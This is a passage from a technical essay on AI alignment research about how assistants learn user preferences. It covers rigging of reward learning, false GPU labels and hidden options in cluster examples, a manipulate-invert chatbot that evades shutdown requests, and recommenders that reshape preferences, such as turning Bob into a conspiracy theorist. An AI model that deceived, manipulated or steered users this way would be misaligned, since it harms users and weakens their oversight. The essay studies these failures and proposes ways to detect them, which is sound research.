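The article proposes two remedies. The robot could learn users' preferences about the learning process itself. Most would object to a robot that avoids them, and it could treat that objection as an instruction. Or its designers could give it a fixed, indirect definition of its goal as the utility it would expect after all its interactions with the user, including future ones. It would then value the correction as information. This definition relies on a correct model of how the user's words depend on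 what they want. If the model is wrong, the robot could rig the result, as the menu planner did with the photograph.

### Experiments in a small grid world

Armstrong and colleagues put the career example on a grid of twelve squares. From its starting square, the assistant can step north to a pile of money, worth 10 under R_B, or south to a stethoscope, worth 1 under R_D. The father stands one step to the west and the mother two steps to the east. Each step reduces the assistant's reward by 0.1. The first parent the assistant visits fixes its reward function, and until then it uses an even mixture of R_B and R_D.

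To measure the damage, they stipulated that the mother's answer is the correct one. They compared the standard assistant with a counterfactual assistant, whose goal is whatever the mother would say if it went to her. They trained both with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error, and ran each setup 1,000 times. The best policies score as follows:

| What the assistant expects | Standard assistant, by its own count | Standard assistant, true score | Counterfactual assistant |
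|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers, even odds | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Agreement, even odds on each career | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is sure to say "banker", the counterfactual assistant walks straight to the money and scores 10 − 0.1 = 9.9. The standard assistant also knows what she will say, but its rule makes R_B certain only after she has said it, so it walks to her and back before collecting the money. This takes five steps and scores 9.5, so the assistant loses 0.4 by asking a question whose answer it already knew.

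When both parents would say "doctor", the standard assistant refuses to ask, because any answer would commit it to R_D, which gives at most 0.7 after a visit to the father. If it asks nobody, R_B keeps half the weight in its goal, and the money is worth ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 by its own count. Its true score is −0.1, because it took a step and collected the wrong object. Another of Armstrong's posts, *Probabilities weights sums pretty much the same for reward*, explains that if an agent expects to learn nothing more, being 50–50 between two reward functions is the same as having one goal that gives each half the weight. An assistant that benefits from such a mixture has a reason to leave it unresolved, so if it expects Alice to tell it to stop sending burgers, it may avoid the subject and keep sending some.

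With independent answers, the standard assistant goes to the father because he is nearer. It scores 9.7 or 0.7, an average of 5.2, compared with 5.0 for going to the mother. But the parents disagree half the time, and the assistant then gets the wrong object and a true score of −0.3. The overall average is ½ × 5.2 + ½ × (−0.3) = 2.45. This process is unriggable, so preventing rigging would not have helped. The size of the loss depends on the assumption that the mother is right. If the father were the proper authority, the true score would be 5.2. A designer faces the same choice when an assistant can learn about Alice either from her clicks, which take no extra effort to collect, or by asking her. If the rule treats the two as interchangeable, the assistant will use the clicks.

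All these scores can be worked out by hand. The experiments confirm what the best policies are under these rules, and a Q-learning agent found them in a world with 36 possible states. The experiments do not estimate how often a much larger system would find similar strategies.

### Keeping the average and reversing the goal

Even when a learning process is unriggable, the agent can sometimes do more than choose a poor source. In another of the paper's examples, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides both its side and its goal. On heads it plays white and gets 1 if white wins. On tails it plays black and gets 1 if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals without swapping the sides. Either way, it has even odds of wanting white to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent chooses to swap, because it then wants its own side to lose, and losing on purpose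 is much easier than winning.

Shah gave a more everyday version in the Alignment Newsletter (2020). Sandra, a student, could manipulate her teacher into setting early deadlines for easy projects and late ones for hard projects, without changing the overall mix of deadlines. He thought even uninfluenceability might permit this, depending on how one formalizes the example.

In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggested an analogy with medical trials. An unriggable process is like a treatment with no average effect, which may still help some patients and harm others, while an uninfluenceable process is like a treatment that has no effect on anyone.

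The two properties are closely related mathematically. Armstrong and colleagues proved that for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of environments, with the same expected reward functions. In the example of the child whose parents answer independently, the uninfluenceable process assigns 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D to the environment where both parents would say "banker", and an even mixture of R_B and R_D to those where they disagree. After the mother says "banker", these average to R_B, the same result as in the original process.

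The expected reward functions match, so the best policies match too, and the chess player would still swap. The formal property guarantees that the assistant learns about some fact it can't change, but the designer still has to check that it is the intended fact.

Armstrong's *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* (2021) adds that processes which are unriggable but influenceable are unstable, and generally become riggable if the agent can gain extra information. In the example of the child with independent parents, the child can't shift the average by choosing which parent to ask. But if it overhears that the mother favours banking and the father medicine, it can rig the result, and will ask the mother. An assistant that reads a user's messages before deciding what to ask has many chances to pick up similar information.

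### Learning what the user would have said

Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer picks a default policy π₀ that gathers information, and sets the goal to whatever the original process would have returned if the assistant had followed it:

P(R | η, μ) = Σₕ P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h, ρ)

In the grid world, the default policy was to walk east to the mother. With the envelope, the instruction becomes "maximise the reward function that would have been in here in an hour if we had not turned you on". The assistant can still write its own message and put it in the envelope, but it learns nothing from doing so about what would otherwise have been there. For Alice, the goal could be what she would have answered to neutral questions on the first day. The assistant could then advertise burgers all year without changing the answer it is looking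 for.

The assistant can't observe that hypothetical conversation without holding it, so otherwise it has to estimate the result from its model of Alice. The default policy also needs care, because if it asks leading questions on the first day, the learning process will recover misleading answers and still be uninfluenceable. The process will disregard any later, genuine change in what Alice wants.

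The paper acknowledges a larger drawback. Designers have to define many things in advance, rigorously enough for a machine to apply, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". A learning process that humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Preventing rigging therefore conflicts with the need to correct an assistant whose model turns out to be wrong, since the assistant could also steer any process for redefining its goal. A separate stop command, which Carey recommended, avoids part of this conflict because it halts the assistant without redefining its goal. The paper leaves open whether a learning process could be "almost unriggable" and still easy to modify.

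They also describe a purely algebraic repair, which adds a correction to the learned reward function after each action so that the expected reward function is the same whichever action the assistant takes. Suppose one action makes the assistant learn R for certain, while another makes it learn R or R′ with equal probability. If the first action is the default, and the assistant takes the second and learns R, the correction changes R to 1.5R − 0.5R′. The assistant is then rewarded for lowering R′, even though nobody had suggested that R′ was bad.

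### Does a fixed prior solve the problem?

In May 2020, Armstrong and Shah debated on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, whether a designer can rule out rigging by giving the assistant a prior over θ and a rule for updating it. A designer might expect this to work because θ never changes in an assistance game.

Armstrong's post *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* argued that nearly all of the difficulty lies in updating the prior rather than choosing it. Behaviour reveals preferences only with what he called a bridging law, an assumption about how a person's actions relate to what they want. If someone keeps returning to a restaurant for its Sichuan hot pot and recommends it to friends, they probably like it. The same visits are little evidence of that if they owe money to the owner, who is a mobster.

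CIRL's bridging law is that the human knows her reward function and acts on it, with at most random errors. If the assistant can predict that a person given heroin will ask for more, this law implies that the person likes heroin, and supplying it may become the assistant's best policy. A more accurate law would be that people know their own preferences imperfectly and have biases, but Armstrong considered that far too vague to use.

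Shah replied that it depends on how the assistant is built. He agreed that if an estimator updates its beliefs by a fixed rule, and a separate actor with a better model of the world maximises whatever the estimator reports at the end, the actor would rig the estimator. But a single policy that is optimal for a whole assistance game can't rig what it learns, because the game contains a true reward function and the policy's beliefs about it must obey the rules of probability. With a wrong model of people, such an assistant might still give someone heroin to see whether they like it, conclude that they do, and give them more. Shah counted this as an error in learning, because the assistant is not trying to bias its own evidence.

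His newsletter illustrates the separate estimator with fruit. A robot scores 1 for serving Alice the fruit she likes, and its rule is to infer that she likes whichever fruit she eats. Suppose it always succeeds in serving an apple but drops half the bananas, and Alice is equally likely to prefer either. If it leaves out both fruits, lets her choose and then serves her favourite, it averages 0.75. If it throws the bananas away, she eats an apple, so it infers that she likes apples and scores 1 by its own count. The true average is 0.5, because half the time she wanted a banana. An assistant that updated correctly would know that eating the only fruit available reveals nothing about her preference, so it would expect 0.5 from throwing the bananas away and would keep them.

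Armstrong answered that his argument did not depend on splitting the system in two. The estimator's only definition of bias is its bridging law, so the estimator and actor can both treat heroin as what the person wants. Charlie Steiner, another participant, thought the heroin example fit ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers preferences from behaviour, better than CIRL, because in CIRL a person who knew what she wanted would try to tell the assistant. In a follow-up post, *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Armstrong granted that CIRL is slightly safer for this reason. But a very capable assistant could predict when she would object without waiting for her to do so, and then only the bridging law would matter.

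The follow-up post also constructs a reward function that a careful Bayesian assistant could arrive at. Suppose people say no to heroin if asked beforehand and yes if asked after receiving it. One function that fits both facts is

R = I_asked × R_no heroin + I_forced × R_heroin

where I_asked is 1 if the assistant asks first, I_forced is 1 if it forces the drug on the person before asking, and each is 0 otherwise. If R_heroin is easier to satisfy, the best policy is to force the drug on the person. This function is fixed throughout, and no part of the assistant has tricked another.

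Banning all reward functions of this form would also rule out some legitimate ones. For example, a patient may want an operation if she consents to it and not otherwise. An assistant that expects the operation to go well then has a reason to talk her into consenting, so the designer has to specify which methods of persuasion are acceptable.

Shah's comments on the follow-up post narrowed the disagreement. He had claimed only that an optimal policy does not rig the learning process relative to the game's own prior, and he denied that writing down an assistance game automatically makes a system safe. He agreed that updating on the assumption that humans are rational would probably be unsafe, and that assistance games do not come close to handling people who learn new preferences. For example, an assistant might persuade someone to keep trying strawberries until they become a favourite food.

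Armstrong added a note that he seemed to have misunderstood Shah's point. He accepted that there is no rigging when the prior and the updates concern things the assistant can't influence, but warned that many rules only appear to meet this condition. One such rule starts at 50–50 between "cake" and "death" and updates according to what the programmer says, so the assistant can rig it completely by influencing the programmer.

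They eventually agreed on the mathematics, and each had identified a separate fault. The menu planner's photograph is an example of the fault Shah had in mind, and a designer can fix it by making the estimator account for the planner's actions. That fix will not help if the model of the user treats a request for more heroin as proof that the user wants it. The designer then has to change that assumption about people, and a fixed prior over θ does not help in choosing a replacement.

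### Testing for steering

The definitions suggest a test with simulated users whose θ the designer knows. The designer creates 1,000 simulated Alices, 700 of whom put health first, and runs each one twice, once with the trained assistant and once with a fixed script of neutral questions. If the average final belief in "health first" is 0.70 with the script but 0.53 with the assistant, the assistant is steering.

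Checking averages would not detect the chess player's swap, so the designer should also check the assistant's beliefs against users' actual preferences. Of the users the assistant considers 80 per cent likely to put health first, about 80 per cent should actually do so. With the burger photograph, the faulty estimator would also fail this check, because it would give "health first" a probability of 0.28 after a burger order, when the true share is 0.51.

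Logs of the assistant's questions can reveal the failures from the grid world. An assistant that keeps asking questions whose answers it can already predict may be seeking permission for what it already planned to do. One that stops asking when an answer would commit it to harder work may be staying uncertain to avoid that work. If two sources often disagree and the assistant consults only the one that is easier to consult, the designer should decide which source has authority and write that into the rule.

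Simulated users behave as the designer thinks people behave. If the simulator and the assistant share a mistaken assumption, such as that people always want what they ask for, the assistant's beliefs will match the simulated users' preferences and it will pass the test. Trials with real people can expose some of these errors. For example, the designer can ask a random half of users neutral questions before they first use the assistant, and later compare their answers with what the assistant concluded about them. A gap is a reason to investigate but does not prove steering, because the users may have changed their minds.

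## Checking whether the assistant's questions can become manipulation

The test for steering compares the assistant with a fixed script of neutral questions. An assistant that chooses its own questions may depart from that script even if it can't bias what it learns, because knowing θ would let it serve the user better and neutral questions may be a slow or inefficient way to find out. An assistant that already knows θ doesn't have this reason to depart from the script, so in this case uncertainty itself gives the assistant an incentive to act on the user. Even when preferences are fixed, the designer has to check how far the assistant would go to learn them.

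### A false choice that reveals a real preference

Emmons and colleagues describe a user who runs jobs on a computing cluster, a set of shared machines called nodes. Some nodes have graphics processors (GPUs), and the others use only ordinary processors (CPUs) from Intel or AMD. The user has a strong preference between GPU and CPU nodes and a weak one between Intel and AMD, and the assistant knows neither. Today she chooses between two nodes. Later the assistant must choose between a GPU node and a CPU node for her. The right choice is worth 1 today and 10 later, and a wrong choice is worth 0.

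Suppose both of today's nodes are CPU nodes, one Intel and one AMD. If the assistant shows her this, she takes the processor she prefers, which reveals nothing about GPUs. But the assistant can also label one of them as a GPU node. She then chooses by her stronger preference, and the assistant learns what it needs for the later job, though she gets the processor she prefers only half the time. If the assistant starts with even odds on her GPU preference, its options are worth:

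| What the assistant does | Today | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the true list and guesses later | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Labels one node as a GPU node | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Shows the true list and asks about GPUs, at a cost of c | 1 − c | 10 | 11 − c |
| Already knows her preference | 1 | 10 | 11 |

The false label makes her worse off by 0.5 today and better off by 5 later. An assistant designed only to satisfy her preferences will therefore use it, unless it can easily ask her.

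Even a fairly confident assistant would do this. If it is 90 per cent sure that she prefers GPUs, showing the true list and acting on its best guess is worth 1 + 9 = 10, which is still less than 10.5. Showing the true list becomes the better choice only above 95 per cent. If the later choice covers ten jobs, that threshold rises to 99.5 per cent. The incentive is strongest when an assistant is new to its user, because it knows little about her and has many decisions ahead.

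For Alice, the equivalent is a menu that lists a burger on a night when the restaurant has only salads. If she clicks on the burger, the assistant learns something about her taste, tells her the burger has sold out, and sends a salad.

### When honest questions remove the incentive

The formal result depends on how the user chooses. Emmons and colleagues say that a user acts naively if she takes the option with the highest immediate reward whenever her choice doesn't affect the future state of the world, so she won't give up immediate reward to send the assistant a message. They say that an assistant interferes at the action level if an otherwise identical action would have told the user more. It interferes at the policy level if another policy with the same effects would have told her more, even though she knows which policy the assistant follows.

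Their Proposition 5.2 states that there is an assistance game in which every optimal pair of policies has either a user who doesn't act naively or an assistant that interferes at both levels. At least one optimal pair combines a naive user with an interfering assistant. The result still holds if the assistant has no private information, or if it can send the user any message.

The cluster has an optimal solution without false labels. The user could pick the node on the left to mean "I prefer GPUs" and the one on the right to mean "I prefer CPUs", whatever processors they contain. This solution is also worth 10.5. But she and the assistant would have to agree on the code beforehand, and she would have to ignore what she wants today, so the authors consider the solution implausible.

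The remedy is to let the user and the assistant send each other messages freely. Theorem 5.3 shows that some optimal pair then has a naive user, who takes what she sees at face value, and an assistant that interferes at neither level. In the cluster example, she says that she prefers GPUs, and the total is 11.

In discussing a related theorem on messages from the assistant to the user, Emmons and colleagues note that real messages take the user time and effort, and that the two sides will sometimes misunderstand each other. They therefore expect interference to matter even for assistants that can send text. In the table, asking beats the false label only if the burden of the question on her is less than 0.5. If the question is no burden but one user in ten misunderstands it and answers wrongly, asking is worth 1 + 9 = 10, and the false label is again better.

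A one-line question in a chat takes little time or effort, so the incentive to lie should usually be weak. The incentive is stronger for an assistant that makes hundreds of small decisions a day, or one that has to ask a beginner about processors.

### Hiding options to pass on knowledge

An assistant may also hide information because it knows something that the user doesn't. In another example from the paper, a user lists the available versions of CUDA, software that lets programs run on Nvidia's GPUs. Only the assistant can see which versions work with her other software, and its only way to affect her choice is to remove versions from the list. If four are available and one works, she has a one in four chance of picking it from the full list. The assistant's best policy is to remove the other three, leaving only the version that works.

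Hiding the incompatible versions is interference at the action level, and every optimal pair of policies in this game involves it. But a user who knows the policy learns more from the short list than from the full one, because she can also infer which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal pair always avoids interference at the policy level. That result doesn't help a user who doesn't know the policy and concludes that the missing versions don't exist. A message such as "I have hidden three versions that won't work with your software" would fix this.

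If the assistant has no private information, it never needs to interfere at the action level with a user who plays optimally. Suppose an installation succeeds half the time, and running an experiment afterwards yields a reward of 1 if it succeeded and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment yields −0.5 on average, so the user does best to skip it and get 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the user can run the experiment only after a success and average 0.5. The optimal assistant therefore reveals its own errors, whereas RLHF can reward a model for hiding them.

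### Sparing an error-prone user a hard choice

An assistant can have an incentive to hide information from a user who makes mistakes, even when neither has private knowledge. Suppose the user must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show her either a short summary of which setting is better or the full manual, which also includes how much better it is.

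The user is Boltzmann-rational, with a parameter β that multiplies the rewards before the model turns them into probabilities. A higher β means fewer mistakes. At β = 1, a user who has read the summary expects the better setting to be worth 4 on average, so her expected payoff is

4 × e⁴ / (e⁴ + 1) ≈ 3.928

With the manual, she knows whether she is choosing between 7 and 0 or between 1 and 0:

½ × 7 × e⁷ / (e⁷ + 1) + ½ × e / (e + 1) ≈ 3.862

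The summary's advantage is 0.066. A user who learns that the difference is only 1 picks the wrong setting 27 per cent of the time, while a user who has read only the summary does so less than 2 per cent of the time.

In this example, the assistant gives the least reliable users (those with β below about 0.77) the manual instead of the simpler summary, because an erratic user takes much more care when she sees that 7 is at stake. At β = 0.5, for instance, the manual is worth 3.71 and the summary 3.52.

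The whole effect comes from the Boltzmann model's assumption that people become careless when they learn that little is at stake. The length of the manual plays no part in the calculation. A gain of less than 2 per cent is a weak reason to withhold a manual from someone, especially if the model of her errors may be wrong. But an assistant that simply maximises expected reward would withhold it. More communication wouldn't change this, because the extra information causes the mistakes.

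Emmons and colleagues also simulated an assistant that has information the user lacks but destroys other information when it hides options. A user chooses one of five products, each worth the sum of two qualities with random values between 0 and 1. The user sees one quality of every product. The assistant sees the other quality, but only for some products, and it can hide products but can't describe them. They ran 30,000 simulated games for each setting.

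With two private observations, the assistant did best against a nearly random user by hiding four products, which amounts to choosing for her. Hiding became more costly as the user became more careful, because it removed products that she could have judged better herself. With no private observations, every additional hidden product lowered the payoff, and with more of them the assistant had more reason to hide products. The averages for two private observations are easy to work out at the extremes:

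| Products hidden | User who picks at random | User who always picks the best she can see |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| One | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| Four | 1.21 | 1.21 |

Hiding one product helps both users a little. Hiding four helps the random user a lot but leaves the careful user worse off than hiding none. An assistant that underestimates how carefully its user chooses will hide too much, and since she never sees the hidden products, her choices give it little evidence of the mistake.

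### Distorting an answer and then decoding it

In the off-switch game, the assistant has a reason not to distort Alice's answer only if the distortion destroys information. If the assistant knows exactly how it distorted her answer, it can work out what she would have said.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe a chatbot that can influence whether its user asks it to stop. Under their "manipulate-invert" policy, the chatbot manipulates her and then does the opposite of what she says, so when she is unhappy, she asks for more conversation and the chatbot stops. It stops whenever she would really want it to, just as it would under a policy of leaving her alone and obeying her. A designer who looked only at whether the conversation stopped at the right times couldn't tell the two policies apart.

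The difference appears if the user comes to want, above all, for the chatbot to do as she says. Manipulate-invert then scores −1, while shutting the chatbot down scores 0. Carey and Everitt call a policy obstructive when a change like this can make the policy worse for the user than shutdown. They prove that, over a broad class of changes, the only way to avoid obstruction is to obey shutdown requests and keep the user in a position to make them when needed.

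An appendix applies the idea to an assistant that is uncertain about its user's preferences, as in CIRL. Suppose Alice is choosing among three meals numbered 0, 1 and 2. A manipulative menu makes her name the next meal in the list instead of the one she wants, or meal 0 if she wants meal 2. The assistant reverses this shift and serves the meal she wants.

The decoding fails if the assistant's model of Alice is wrong. The appendix is inconsistent about how she might differ from the model. In the text, she answers accurately despite the manipulation, but in the figure's caption, the manipulation distorts her answer in a different way. If Alice names the meal she wants, subtracting one gives the wrong meal. If the menu shifts her answer by two places, subtracting one still leaves it one place out. The assistant is wrong every time in both cases, whereas one that asked plainly and served the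 meal she named would always be right.

The assistant needs some reason to prefer the manipulative menu. Suppose the right meal is worth 1 and the wrong one −1, and the menu also saves Alice a little time, worth 0.1. If the assistant gives its model of her a probability p of being right, manipulating and decoding is worth

1.1p − 0.9(1 − p) = 2p − 0.9

Asking a plain question is worth 1, so the assistant manipulates her if p is above 0.95. Her dinner then depends on a theory about her that she has never seen, and the benefit is small.

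The previous check would not catch this policy, because an assistant with a correct model has accurate beliefs about θ and hasn't steered them. The fix for the burger photograph doesn't help either. It stops the assistant from drawing false conclusions, but it also removes one of the assistant's reasons not to use the photograph.

Carey and Everitt's stricter standard, shutdown instructability, also leaves some manipulation possible. It requires the agent to obey shutdown requests, keep the user able to judge when to make them, and remain safe to turn off. Carey and Everitt point out that such an agent could still manipulate people into giving it more computing power while curing cancer, as long as the overall result was good for them.

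### Acting on people to see how they react

An assistant can also learn about someone without distorting anything, by acting on them and watching how they respond. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes an autonomous car that plans to edge into a human driver's lane to find out how that person drives. In simulations and a study with people, this probing estimated the human's internal state significantly better than passive observation.

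Suppose an attentive driver brakes 90 per cent of the time when the car edges over, and a distracted one 30 per cent. If the car starts by assigning a probability of 0.5 to the driver being attentive, that probability rises to 0.75 if the driver brakes and falls to 0.125 if not. On an empty road both drivers would behave the same, so watching them would leave the probability at 0.5.

The car really is moving over, so it isn't deceiving anyone, but it is putting pressure on someone who hasn't agreed to a test. In an assistance game, a user's alarm lowers the shared reward, so the assistant takes it into account if its model of her includes alarm. The other driver is not the car's user, so the designer has to add that driver's interests to the objective separately.

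People may also respond differently once they have met a few such cars. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) reports benefits from probing in driving simulations, but it assumes that the way the human responds stays the same and suggests relaxing this assumption in later work. A driver who learns that the car always backs off may stop braking, and the car would then mistake an attentive driver for a distracted one.

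*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) extends the concern to vehicles that talk to their drivers. When a vehicle explains a manoeuvre or prepares its driver to take over, and then adapts to the driver's response, it helps shape the behaviour it is observing. Feng recommends judging such systems by whether drivers understand what is happening, rely on the vehicle appropriately and can act in time. A vehicle could do badly on all three measures even if it predicts its driver's behaviour accurately.

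Alice's assistant could do something similar by announcing that it is about to order a burger, just to see whether she objects. This is the proposal from the off-switch game if the assistant would place the order, but a bluff if it has no intention of doing so.

### When the user has to teach

One reason for an assistant to probe is that a user's ordinary behaviour can fit two different preferences equally well. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* shows how this ambiguity can leave a user unable to get what she wants. In its example, a person and a robot take turns to build one of two shapes out of blocks. They have already stacked two blocks. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

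A user who wants A places her next block at the side. A user who wants B can place it in either position, because the robot can add the other, and so she picks the side half the time. If the robot starts with probability b that she wants A, then after seeing a block at the side its belief is

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

At b = 0.3 this is only 0.46, so the robot still expects B and places its block on top. If she had placed hers on top, it would have ruled out A and added one at the side. Either move leads to shape B, so a user who wants A can't get it. The same is true whenever b is below one third. Being more careful wouldn't help her, because the calculation already assumes she makes no mistakes.

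In the paper's solution, the user chooses actions that teach the robot her goal, and the robot expects this. A user who wants B then always places her block on top, and loses nothing by doing so. A block at the side now means A, so the robot's belief in A rises to 1, even if it started very low. The paper proves that one such exchange is enough whenever each goal has its own signal and the user loses nothing by sending it. In the cluster, the user would lose 0.5 by using a similar code, because she would have to ignore her preference between processors.

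Expecting to be taught helps the robot only if users actually teach. If b = 0.3 and the user acts without trying to teach, a robot that reads her literally builds the right shape 70 per cent of the time, because it always builds B. A robot that expects teaching succeeds only 65 per cent of the time, because it mistakes half of the users who want B for users who want A. When users do teach, the robot that expects it succeeds every time. The authors answer that expecting teaching makes the robot more responsive, so a user can always get the shape she wants once she knows how it interprets her actions. That is a good argument for telling users how the assistant interprets theirs.

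### Questions that help to form the answer

In all these examples, the user has a preference before anyone asks about it. But Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviews evidence that people often construct their preferences while answering. Methods of asking that ought to be equivalent can produce systematically different answers. In an example from Lichtenstein and Slovic's *The Construction of Preference*, a person may choose one option over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected (a "preference reversal"). Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if different procedures rank the same options differently.

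Suppose Alice would choose a salad over a burger, but would name a higher price for the burger if the assistant asked what each was worth to her. If the assistant can predict this and treats either answer as final, it can choose its goal by choosing its question, as a child might choose which parent to ask. Modeling Alice's preferences as a fixed θ doesn't tell the designer which answer is right.

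In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a system to help people construct their preferences. In their main study, 21 participants judged whether a simulated apple picker was behaving respectfully towards its neighbours. A language model read their explanations, guessed which features they were using and suggested others to consider. The participants responded, explained further examples and then labelled 50 new scenarios.

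The resulting model predicted their labels with 68 per cent balanced accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for a similar system without the reflective dialogue. Balanced accuracy gives both kinds of label equal weight. In a second study, nine people judged moral dilemmas about a self-driving car, and accuracy rose from 53 to 65 per cent. Interviews after the first study showed that the system's suggestions "actively shaped" some participants' definitions of respect, while others kept their original views.

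Blair and colleagues see this as a benefit of reflection, and it may well be one. But the participants supplied their labels after the dialogue, so we can't tell from the accuracy figures whether the system got better at finding out what they already thought or gave them ideas that it could then predict. Comparing these labels with labels from before the dialogue, or from people who never had it, would help.

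*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system closer to the assistant in the theory. The system keeps a probability distribution over how much an investor cares about things like risk and fees, and it chooses questions mainly by the expected reduction in its uncertainty about the best portfolio. In tests on five types of simulated investor, the gap in value between its recommendation and the investor's best option after five questions was more than 90 per cent smaller than with two earlier systems.

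The simulated investors had fixed preferences, so the test shows that the questions were efficient but can't show whether they would change a real person's mind. A question that pushes an undecided investor into a firm view also reduces the system's uncertainty. It could score as well on information gain alone as a question that reveals a view the investor already held.

### Telling a fair question from a manipulative one

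A useful test is whether a question would still work if the user knew what the assistant was doing and why. This is more useful than banning all influence, which would rule out asking altogether because every question may influence the user a little. The cluster assistant could say, "Both nodes have only CPUs. If one had a GPU, would you take it?" It would learn the same thing, and the user would still get the processor she prefers. The false label's only advantage is that it saves her the effort of answering. The manipulative menu fails the test because Alice would correct for the distortion herself if she knew about it, and the assistant would then decode her choice as the wrong meal.

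Emmons and colleagues suggest that a system could tell users when it is withholding information and let them override that decision. For the command settings, the assistant could offer the summary with a link to the manual. Some users will open the manual and, according to the Boltzmann model, do slightly worse, but the choice is theirs, and the model may be wrong about them.

Disclosure alone isn't enough, because the burger photograph may still influence Alice after she learns its purpose, and even an honest suggestion can shape an answer. A fair question must also let her refuse to answer or say she doesn't know, without penalty. The assistant should then take her answer at face value. If she names a meal, she should get that meal unless the assistant tells her why it thinks she meant something else.

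A designer can test much of this directly. An automatic check can compare every option the assistant displayed with what was available, which would catch the false GPU label and the missing versions of CUDA. The designer can also simulate users who answer literally, contrarily or as teachers, to see whether a plain request works for all of them or only for those who fit the assistant's model.

To test for constructed preferences, the designer can split a group at random and ask each half the same question in a different form. If 60 per cent of one half put health first when choosing between meals, but only 45 per cent of the other half do when pricing them, the assistant should treat the preference as unsettled and ask both ways. Asking again a week later shows whether the answers last. The designer should also check which form the assistant picks when it is free to choose. If it favours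 the form whose answers are easier to satisfy, the designer should no longer let it choose the wording.

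## Checking what the assistant gains if preferences can change

So far, Alice has had one fixed preference. The assistant could misread it, bias its own evidence about it or ask about it unfairly, but couldn't change it. If her preferences can change, the assistant can also change them to match its guess.

### A decision process with changing preferences

Carroll and colleagues model this situation with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent that acts step by step in a world whose next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. The dynamic version is

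M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, {R_θ}⟩

where S is the set of world states, Θ the set of preferences the user might come to have, and A the set of actions open to the assistant. The transition rule T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) gives the probability of the next state and the next preference together. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a user with preference θ gives to one step.

In the assistance game, T changes only the state of the world. Here T also changes θ, so the assistant's actions can affect what the user wants. The assistant also sees θ at every step, which lets a designer study what the assistant gains by changing preferences separately from what it gains by learning them.

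A designer can use this model to apply the earlier test for an influence incentive. The test compares how likely each whole path of preferences (θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on) is under an objective's best policies and under a policy that does nothing.

To work out which policy is best, the designer must decide whose preferences score each step. Real-time reward uses the preferences the user has at that moment:

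U_RT = Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Scoring each moment by the user's preferences at that moment sounds fair, because the person who judges the moment is the one living through it. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning already do this implicitly, since each click reflects what the user prefers when she clicks. Initial reward, which scores everything by the user's starting preferences, is one of several alternatives.

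### How long it takes to pay for changing Bob

Bob, who appeared earlier as the man a system turns into a conspiracy theorist, shows what real-time reward can recommend. At each step the system can do nothing or show him conspiracy content. The content makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his former self. His scores are:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
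|---|---|---|
| Bob as he starts | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

A system that shows the content at every step scores −100 once, because the original Bob judges the first step, and 100 at each step after that. Over a horizon of H steps it earns −100 + 100(H − 1), while doing nothing earns 10H:

| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always show the content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
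| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Influencing Bob therefore gives the system more reward than not influencing him at any horizon above 2. Continuing also remains better than stopping, because a system that stopped would receive −100 from the converted Bob before the original Bob came back.

Giving Bob a much lower first score than −100 would only postpone the result, though a defender of real-time reward could argue that such a score is more accurate if he truly hates the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist. At −10,000, influencing him still yields more total reward from the 113th step on. Carroll and colleagues also consider letting the original Bob raise his objection in proportion to the horizon, but the converted Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and the escalation would never end.

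Their Theorem 1 generalizes this. Suppose the world is finite and has no randomness, a user has two possible preferences, and the assistant can permanently switch her from one to the other. If her long-run average reward can be higher after the switch than the best average available without it, then over a long enough horizon every policy that maximizes real-time reward makes the switch. The proof works because the reward lost by switching her is fixed, while the gain accumulates. If a switch loses 100 units of reward and adds 0.1 per step, the gain makes up for the loss after about 1,000 steps. An assistant that handles 20 requests a day, with one step per request, would reach that point in 50 days.

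The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob's case, because he reverts when the system does nothing, but the arithmetic gives the same result. The theorem also depends on adding up rewards without discounting. If each step counted for only 90 per cent as much as the one before, a permanent gain of 0.1 a step would add up to only 0.9 and would never offset a loss of 100.

### When both versions of the user object

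Carroll and colleagues give another example, in which the user prefers that the system do nothing, both before and after it influences her. At first she scores doing nothing at 5 and the influencing action at 0. Once influenced, she scores them at 25 and 20. The action could be a daily pep talk that she always finds annoying but that makes her rate everything higher the next day. The system can't be defended here, as it might be in Bob's case, on the ground that the later user is glad of what happened.

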